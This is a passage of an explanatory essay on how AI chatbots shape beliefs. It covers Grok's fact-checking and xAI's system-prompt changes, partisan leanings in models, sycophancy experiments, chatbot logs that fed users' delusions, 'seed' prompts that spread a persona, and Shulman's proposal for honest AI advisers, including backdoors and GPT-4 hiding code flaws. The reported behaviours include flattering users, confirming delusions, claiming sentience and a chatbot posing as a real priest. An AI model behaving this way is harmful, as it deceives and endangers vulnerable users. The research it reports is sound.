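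But "as much as a web search" is a modest achievement, and chatbots still make many mistakes. Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. It is also unclear how many people use chatbots to learn about elections. In a February 2026 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), 39% of American voters said they were likely to use them to learn about candidates or elections. By October, only 8% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were using them for election information.

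### Grok as a fact-checker

People on X can tag Grok in a reply to ask whether a post is true. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault and colleagues, examined 1,671,841 such requests in English, made between February and September 2025 to Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also replies on X. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Members of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts by Democrats, and both bots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate.

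Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. In a newer version of the study, which used 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers themselves (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*).

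Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but that is a low standard. If they disagree about four posts in ten, there is often no single expert verdict on a viral post for chatbots to converge on.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a verdict when they were told it came from Grok, though not when they were told it came from Perplexity. A chatbot can apparently acquire a partisan reputation that limits whose beliefs it can correct.

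Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared its answers with Community Notes, a system in which volunteers on X write and rate corrections. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. If Grok was right, people doubted accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. In a sample, Perplexity agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Propaganda can work by making people doubt accurate reports, and Grok can help by confirming that a post is accurate, which the older systems rarely do. Community Notes cannot display such a confirmation, and only about 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts are "true".

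Grok is also fast. It typically answered in 59 seconds, while the typical Community Note that X displayed appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. X ever displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts that users asked Grok about. But just 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so most readers had to trust the verdict without a source to check.

Grok's fact-checking record was mixed in wartime. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting verdicts during the June 2025 war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated images, but in other cases answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

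Grok may be replacing the volunteers who write and rate Community Notes on X. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, people wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. A note appears only if enough volunteers rate it helpful, whereas one company controls Grok's answers.

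### What xAI changed in 2025

xAI can change Grok's answers quickly through its system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had previously worked at OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that the company had reversed the change (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

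In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. The claim of genocide is unfounded, but Musk had promoted it. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review. The same month, Grok cast unfounded doubt on whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews.

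Musk complained that Grok was too progressive and accused it of "parroting legacy media". Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok made antisemitic posts, named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline that evening. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

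xAI later explained in more detail, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed in force for 16 hours. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the lines that xAI blamed. They include a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which made its replies to hateful posts hateful too.

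When users asked the next version, Grok 4, what it thought about a topic, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and adopted that view. This meant the owner's opinions could shape its answers even if nobody had written them into the model. xAI acknowledged the behavior in a statement quoted by Willison and changed the prompt again.

Smaller changes, which few users would have noticed, show an owner's power more clearly than the posts about Hitler do. For example, WUSF (2025) reports that Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix" that answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

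*The New York Times* tested such changes by giving Grok 41 political questions under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes one question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but answered under the July prompt that the data pointed to the left. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mostly those about government and the economy. But according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

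The newspaper also tested a version for businesses that ran without xAI's political instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Matthews is therefore right that similar training data makes models alike, but an owner can make one model answer differently by adding a few sentences to its prompt. That change reaches every user at once, much faster than China's new textbooks, which took years to reach every province.

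### Different tests, different leanings

Tests in 2026 found that Grok's political leaning depended heavily on the question. In June, *The Washington Post* put disputed political questions to six models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and even Grok gave more one-sided answers favoring the left than the right. Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased* reports that OpenAI told the newspaper it could not replicate the findings. But in an earlier study of how Americans perceive models' answers, participants rated Grok the most left-wing model, the researchers write in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*.

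Four months later, Grok seemed to favor Republican candidates. Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in 479 midterm races and told them not to hedge. It asked about each race three times and let the models search the web. *Does AI Have Party Leanings Too?* (Lin Cheng-chih, 2026) gives the full counts.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
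| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Share of those naming the favoured party | 97% (Democrats) | 92% (Republicans) |

The widely reported figures of 97% and 92% leave out refusals and minor candidates. Counting all answers, GPT named Democrats 75% of the time and Grok named Republicans 66% of the time. Local opinion had a limited effect. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026).

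What the models read may partly explain this. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. When the researchers turned off web search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. They changed both things at once, so the effect of searching is unclear. In November, however, *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models read when voters asked about Senate races and found that Grok often used *The New York Times*.

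Most voters would not have seen these recommendations. Convovo used the versions that software developers build into their own products, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said this made the test unrepresentative of ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple tricks got the apps to make largely the same choices (Dmytro Syzov, 2026, *Grok Chooses Republicans, and OpenAI Chooses Democrats*). He is more concerned about indirect questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, where a leaning could influence an answer that names no candidate.

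These results weaken the convergence argument on questions of value. Models may agree about what a video shows and still disagree about who deserves a vote, a question expertise cannot settle. Their shared left lean on abortion is not convergence on expert knowledge either, and a conservative could reasonably call it one-sided influence on a huge scale.

### Assistants built to hold a line

Musk could choose whether to give Grok a political slant, but Chinese companies have no such choice. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their systems from producing content that incites people to subvert state power. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are supposed to test their models on hundreds of questions that should be refused, and the models should refuse at least 95% of them. The standard also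 limits how often models may refuse harmless questions, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would not meet it.

The results became familiar abroad in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot. When journalists asked its app about the 1989 massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square, it would not discuss the subject. On other subjects, a Chinese model can look much like an American one. In *The Washington Post*'s test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to questions about American politics. The censors care about particular topics, so an audit limited to questions about abortion or taxes would miss the censorship.

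A chatbot that stays silent about Tiananmen gives users nothing to question, unlike one that argues for the Chinese Communist Party. If the chatbot also answers their questions about cooking and homework well, they may trust it more than a newspaper.

DeepSeek published the trained model itself, which let outsiders undo some of this control. In February 2025, Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer the questions Chinese models avoid. This helps people who can access the altered model, but most people in China use whatever services the government permits.

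Churches and religious groups have built assistants too. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, uses Catholic Church documents to answer questions and cites them. Its users know whose teaching they are getting and can read the originals, so it resembles Ruth explaining her movement's beliefs to Jonas. In April 2024, Catholic Answers, an American group that defends Catholic teaching, introduced a chatbot presented as a priest called Father Justin. The chatbot's doctrine was less of a problem than its deception about who was speaking. It told users that it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution. The group removed the character's priestly title within days.

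An assistant limited to one doctrine does not indoctrinate people who are free to consult other assistants. A Catholic who uses Magisterium AI can ask another chatbot for the case against the Church. A member of a closed movement might have only the leader's chatbot, and if the leader could read the conversations, asking a sceptical question would reveal the member's doubts to the leader.

Building a reliably partisan assistant may also be harder than it sounds, at least for a small organisation. The right-wing social network Gab says it built its chatbot, Arya, "with Christian values and conservative principles". In the newspaper's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder thinks Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as other chatbots, or from their answers, and this may also be true of Arya. Training data therefore gives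 some protection against owners who make only light adjustments, but a government that can demand thousands of test questions is not limited to such adjustments.

### Who decides what counts as misinformation

A chatbot that moves people towards expert opinion helps them only if the experts are right. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, which it considered debunked. It stopped that May, after scientists and governments began taking the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. The virus's origin was still unknown, so people who had accepted Facebook's verdict had not learned the truth about it. Such a mistake would be much harder to notice if an AI repeated it in millions of conversations.

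Powerful people can also impose a consensus, which an AI model may then learn. A model trained on Nazi schoolbooks, for example, would have converged on their racial doctrine. Matthews, who likes the idea of a shared reality, points out that the television networks of the 1960s created one partly by excluding people. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in Alabama. A few years later, Smith could say the same things on air without trouble.

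Williams is aware of the danger. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* compares his prediction to the American writer Walter Lippmann's proposal a century ago that official bureaus of experts assemble the facts for citizens and politicians. Williams worries about expert error and about a loss of diversity in people's views. These worries are related, because experts often learn of their mistakes from dissenters who at first look like cranks.

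One answer is for a chatbot to report the evidence and the extent of disagreement, not just the majority view. In early 2021, it could have told people that many virologists thought a natural origin of COVID-19 more likely, but that nobody had proved it. A model's weaker performance on questions that divide economists suggests that this is harder for it than repeating a consensus. Users also seem to want this approach on disputed political topics. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes research in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias. Instructions could move many models to a more neutral stance, which more users trusted.

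Someone still has to decide what "neutral" means. President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that requires models bought by federal agencies to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A rule against bias can protect citizens from a company's politics, but it also gives the current government a say over which answers count as biased. Later governments inherit that power, as the Nazis inherited state radio from the Weimar Republic.

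### When users choose the assistant that suits them

Competition between companies offers some protection against control by any one owner or government. If Grok slants an answer, a user can ask Claude or Gemini. But people may instead choose an assistant that shares their beliefs, and the split between Grok's Republican users and Perplexity's Democratic users suggests that some already do.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested how much harm such choices do. They built two fact-checking chatbots on the same OpenAI model, told one to reflect left-leaning principles and the other right-leaning ones, and limited each to news outlets from its own side. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale before and after asking a bot about them. In the second experiment, participants chose their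 bot after seeing examples of the outlets each one used. Most liberals (89%) and moderates (75%) chose the left-leaning bot, and most conservatives (64%) chose the right-leaning one.

Both bots changed how much participants trusted headlines, and it mattered little whether a bot shared the participant's politics. Trust rose by about one point when a bot correctly called a headline true, and fell by about 0.8 when it correctly called one false. The bots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. Their politics did little to reduce their accuracy because the researchers had also told both to consult independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Partisan assistants could therefore still give their users a largely shared set of facts, if their makers required them to check facts this way.

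A movement doesn't have to adopt that standard or a truth constraint, and users showed little resistance to a bot's errors. When a bot called a true headline false, users' trust in the headline fell by about one point, as much as a correct verdict would have raised it.

Competition rewards accuracy only if customers can recognise it, but people in the conspiracy experiments preferred the chatbot that misled them. Companies may also find it profitable to have one chatbot adapt its answers to each user's views. *AI Pandering* found that ChatGPT and Grok adjusted their confidence in factual claims based on the user's inferred politics.

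### Published rules and outside audits

Users can judge an assistant more easily if they know its instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" affair. With the old prompts, reporters could rerun Grok as it had been in May or July and measure the effect of each change.

But publishing the prompt didn't prevent the July failure, which came two months after xAI had promised more transparency and review. xAI said the failure happened because an update to other code had accidentally restored old instructions. A published prompt also doesn't show how a model was trained, so a company could train a slant into the model without disclosing it to users.

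Outsiders therefore need to test the answers themselves. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes an audit that began during the 2024 American campaign and found that chatbots were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they associated with each candidate shifted over time. During the 2026 midterms, Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* put voters' questions to consumer chatbots every day and collected 274,931 answers. Daily records like these would show a sudden change, such as the one Musk promised would be made by morning.

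Auditors also need a standard for judging influence on questions with no agreed right answer. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose one based on deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. They had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with language models to compare how the models shift opinion with how deliberation does. The standard doesn't require a company or government to decide which policy is correct, though someone must still choose the briefing material and the experts for the polls.

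All of these checks require outsiders to have access to the assistant. Convovo's results show that an audit can easily test a different version from the one most people use, and a chatbot may answer a loyal user of two years differently from an auditor with a new account. A government can forbid independent audits and block foreign rivals. A movement that runs a private chatbot for its members can keep its instructions secret, so an audit may depend on a member willing to copy the conversations and show them to an outsider.

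## Chatbots that confirm what their users believe

Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy also includes flattery, but agreement matters more here because it can make users more certain of a false belief. This can happen without anyone having chosen that belief, unlike when a movement builds a chatbot to teach its doctrine.

### How approval turns into agreement

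Sycophancy can arise late in a model's training. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Some scores reflect what users like. Users often like answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The update, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, led the model to flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

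Some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the new version felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it on 28 April. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured user approval, which had helped to cause the problem.

Other companies face the same difficulty. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Even a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score.

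### Agreeable and disagreeable chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people on how a chatbot's agreement affects political views. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The researchers told the chatbot to affirm the views of one group and question those of another. A third group discussed gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about cats and dogs.

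*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeable chatbot made views more extreme by 2.68 points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made views 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. These changes are small and followed one brief chat. The agreeable chatbot was also told to agree, unlike the chatbots people ordinarily use.

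The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and healthcare. The third, which also used Claude and Gemini, tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts made people more extreme, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought they were unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones, which moderated their views, highly biased.

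Chatbots that agree with their users also affect how those users handle private disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single exchange with a sycophantic AI left them less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right than an exchange with a less agreeable AI did. The experiments don't show whether people would have done better with no AI at all.

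One reason people prefer chatbots that agree with them is that agreement makes them feel understood. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

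### Misleading a careful reasoner

A chatbot can mislead a careful person without stating anything false. Batista and Griffiths make this point in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), where they treat sycophancy as a bias in which evidence the user sees. Someone who reasons correctly about a hunch updates the odds with each new example:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the example if the hunch is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

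Suppose a person starts with even odds that a hunch is right, then sees three examples, each twice as likely if the hunch is right than if it is wrong. The odds rise to 8 to 1, or about 89% confidence. But if the AI picked the examples because they fitted the hunch, it would have found them whether or not the hunch was true, so they should not change the odds. In the experiment, people tried to guess a hidden rule about numbers. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their guess between the first round and the third.

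Knowing about a chatbot's sycophancy may not protect users from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) describes a simulation of an ideal reasoner who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how much. This simulated user can still become convinced of something false. An extremely sycophantic chatbot is less dangerous in the model, because the user soon notices and stops trusting it. The simulation shows that even a user who knows the risk can be misled in theory, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

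### Evidence that people correct for flattery

The largest test of how AI affects decisions points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market or judging a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either alone or after talking to an AI. If the AI simply confirmed people's leanings, talking to it should have left those who began on opposite sides further apart than deciding alone did.

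Participants ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but nearly four in ten of its arguments still supported the other side. On tasks with a right answer, people became more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to push people apart.

When the researchers made the AI much more sycophantic, it no longer brought people closer together than deciding alone did, but it didn't drive them apart. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable. This fits the earlier experiments if users like about the amount of agreement they now get but dislike obvious flattery. Companies would then have little reason to increase sycophancy and little commercial reason to reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other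 models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

They suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. This is plausible for someone choosing an investment, especially if they use AI regularly, since people who used it at least weekly did benefit more. It is less plausible for someone who has talked to one chatbot for weeks about a secret mission, and none of the 30 tasks resembled that.

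### Conversations that fed delusions

A delusion is a belief that contrary evidence doesn't change. FlowingData's *When AI chatbots affect real relationships* (2025) quotes a *Rolling Stone* report about a man who began using ChatGPT to organise his day. His partner said that within about five weeks he trusted it over her and wept as he read out its messages, which called him a "spiral starchild" and a "river walker".

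For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained the full chatbot conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, a total of 391,562 messages. One user discussed drugs and supposed discoveries in physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Another user, who believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

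An AI labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own about 78% of the time. By its count, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

The logs record what the chatbots wrote, and in some cases journalists had confirmed the surrounding events. The logs don't show how common such cases are, because people joined the study after being harmed. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group whose founder, Etienne Brisson, searched Reddit for similar stories. He told Michigan Public (2026) that his first ten or so replies included six deaths or hospitalisations, a high figure that reflects his search for people who had been harmed.

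### How common they are, and what causes them

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, the figure Sharma and colleagues cite, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate includes false alarms and people who would have been ill without a chatbot.

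Sharma and colleagues had an AI classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It rated 0.076% of them as having severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. Some of these users claimed to be prophets or gods, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Usually the user asked for confirmation, received it and built a larger claim on top of it. Claude rarely invented claims outright. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some of those users ended relationships or confronted imagined conspirators.

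This evidence doesn't establish how often chatbots cause delusions. Someone who is becoming ill may seek out a chatbot to talk to, and the illness might have followed the same course without it. GPT-4o appears in most of the harmful logs, but it was very widely used. In the experiments, agreement can strengthen a belief slightly in one sitting, and in the logs, chatbots agreed with delusions for months, so it is reasonable to think that they make some cases worse. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, which would allow a better answer.

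### The spiral groups

In 2025 some users began to form groups around what their chatbots told them. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Users typically reported later that their chatbots had "awakened" in April. From about May, they posted the chatbots' manifestos, often about spirals, recursion and consciousness, and joined or started online communities for such chatbots. Lopez calls the shared outlook Spiralism. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* lists other favourite words, including "resonance", "lattice" and "harmonics".

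Members also spread prompts called "seeds", which are supposed to awaken other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half produced a similar character. Strangers arrived at the same ideas partly because they were using the same model and copying one another's prompts.

The withdrawn GPT-4o update probably didn't start the groups. Lopez dates the start of the surge to around the beginning of April, more than three weeks before that update, and suspects that an earlier update on 27 March caused it. She thinks most of these users were not psychotic and some came to no harm. Her evidence is what people chose to post, so it can't show how many took part or how sincerely they believed.

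Her title refers to a more speculative idea, that the chatbot characters behave like parasites that use people to reproduce. A reader who replied to *The Rise of Parasitic AI* offered the simpler explanation that people who think a chatbot is sentient and in danger may believe they are helping it. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, examines what the parasite idea would predict. Until someone tests such predictions, the users' sincere beliefs and the chatbots' tendency to agree with them are enough to explain the users' behaviour.

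### Compared with recruitment by a movement

The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes the groups as cult-like. They offer some of what drew people into the Unification Church, above all constant attention and affirmation. But Moon's recruiters wanted guests to accept an existing doctrine, whereas a sycophantic chatbot develops the user's own ideas. Lopez found a few chatbot characters that opposed Spiralism, and these seemed to be repeating their users' opinions.

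A person alone with a chatbot may have no leader, no fellow members and nobody trying to convert them. This is not indoctrination, because nobody is teaching a set doctrine or punishing doubt. Doubting may even be easier, because a chatbot that agrees with everything may agree with the user's doubts too. But Moore and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against a user's belief. They also found that users feared losing "their" chatbot and devised rituals to preserve its personality, so for these users leaving would mean giving up a companion.

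Human recruiters also get tired and go home, whereas a chatbot is available all night. Most people who attended the church's workshops soon met someone who disagreed with the church. A movement could add the doctrine and community that chatbots now lack.

### Whether companies can train it out

People who hope AI will reduce manipulation assume that it will supply the evidence people lack. DebunkBot did so because researchers had told it to argue, and participants were paid to talk with it. A company has to keep its customers, and WYSU (2026) quotes Cheng and colleagues as saying of chatbots' tendency to agree with users that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement."

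The counterargument is that companies choose what to reward, and can publish rules and train models to follow them. Rules alone are weak protection, since OpenAI's published rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released the sycophantic April update. OpenAI has since begun testing for sycophancy before release and told its models not to affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. By OpenAI's own measure, a 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about severe mental health problems.

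Outside testing supports the claim of progress, though not for every company. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models, including GPT-4o, on 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 harmed users. An AI judged each model's next reply. The table shows how often the replies contained delusional content, such as endorsements of a false belief or claims to be sentient.

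| Model | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without extended reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbots had behaved badly. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o but did better, which shows that sycophancy can get worse from one model to the next. A company can also reduce it, as GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o.

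Chatbots still do worse in long conversations. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies about 4 percentage points more often when a conversation had 100 more earlier messages, even after they allowed for what the earlier replies had said. Researchers at Penn State also found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation, and an assistant that remembers years of conversations will have plenty of material to infer them from.

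Companies have concentrated on stopping chatbots from confirming delusions. Doctors can broadly agree that a chatbot should not tell a frightened person that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Religious and political doctrines are different because millions of healthy people hold beliefs that others consider false, and a company that trained its chatbot to dispute them would offend customers and take sides. A chatbot can therefore become much safer for people in a crisis and still give a contented member of a closed movement no reason to doubt the movement's teaching, unless the member asks for one.

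## The proposal for trustworthy superhuman advisers

Today's chatbots follow their operators' instructions and tend to agree with their users, so a member of a religious movement has good reason to distrust one that criticises the faith. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of advanced AI, thinks future systems could earn that person's trust. In a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described AI advisers that would be better than the best human experts at all kinds of thinking and would cost almost nothing to consult. They would also be honest, and people who distrust one another could each check this. Nobody has built such an adviser, so the case for it depends on argument and on comparisons with much weaker systems.

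### How rivals could come to trust the same answer

Shulman begins with the conflict of interest that arises when officials ask an AI how to regulate the company that makes it. If ChatGPT's advice on regulating OpenAI suits OpenAI, officials can't tell whether the advice is good. His solution has four steps.

1. Developers train an AI to make accurate predictions. For example, they give it data only up to 2021 and score its forecasts for 2022 and 2023.
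2. Researchers look inside the model for the concepts it uses to predict events, which shows what it treats as true.
3. Rival parties, countries and religions each do the same with a model they have trained or chosen themselves.
4. If the models agree, people who can't follow the technical work can still see that groups with opposite interests got the same answer.

He compares this with geology. Religions have incompatible creation stories, but scientists of every religion agree that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago. Newspapers could report the honest AIs' conclusions alongside the claims of interested parties, and readers could easily catch anyone who misreported them.

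Data is scarce for the largest questions because history has happened only once. An AI can learn from the separate careers of a million workers. But if it learns about the 2008 recession, it also gets clues about unemployment and health in those years, so forecasting them is no longer a good test of its skill. Shulman thinks events like the recession can test a forecaster but can't supply most of its training.

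For questions with no known answer, he would first find out which rules of reasoning work on questions with known answers. One rule is to ask whether a conclusion would change if the political sides were swapped. Developers would then train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and improve the rules until the AI failed. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried something similar on a small scale. They had GPT-4 hide flaws in code and tested ways of detecting the flaws, with partial success.

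A truth constraint doesn't prevent people from misleading with accurate facts, so Shulman also suggests a way to detect this. An AI could predict what readers will believe after reading an article and, for questions whose answers are known, compare those beliefs with the answers. If readers come away with false beliefs, the article is misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

All this would be easiest in a future where everyone can train their own adviser. The dangerous period comes earlier, when one company or country is far ahead and won't hand over its model. Even a model that others can inspect might contain a backdoor, a hidden tendency to behave differently when given a secret phrase. Shulman said nobody could reliably rule this out. He suggested that a weaker AI people trust could cross-examine a stronger one they don't, because checking an argument is often easier than finding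 it.

Most people can't check a model, so they need someone on their own side to vouch for it. Shulman's example is Grok, which might persuade Republicans of unwelcome facts because they trust Musk more than other technology executives. But xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 show that the person who vouches for an adviser may also be able to change its answers.

### COVID-19 and the sceptics

Shulman's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thinks good advisers could have prevented or shortened. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion, which would have justified spending $100 billion a year on prevention. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had a reason to play down a problem that they might lose their jobs over. If they had reported it on the advice of an AI that their superiors trusted, they would have been safe from blame. In the United States, advisers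 could have warned the president that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was blocking other laboratories' tests while its own didn't work. They could also have shown that it was worth spending at least ten times as much on producing vaccines early.

Making the advice public would add to the pressure on politicians to follow it. A politician who funds an unproven vaccine risks embarrassment if it fails, but could point to the adviser's recommendation. A politician who ignored advice that everybody had seen would look worse if things went wrong.

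The example benefits from hindsight, and it suits the proposal because most of the people involved wanted the pandemic to end. But the leader of a closed movement may want some members to stay even when he or she knows they would be better off leaving.

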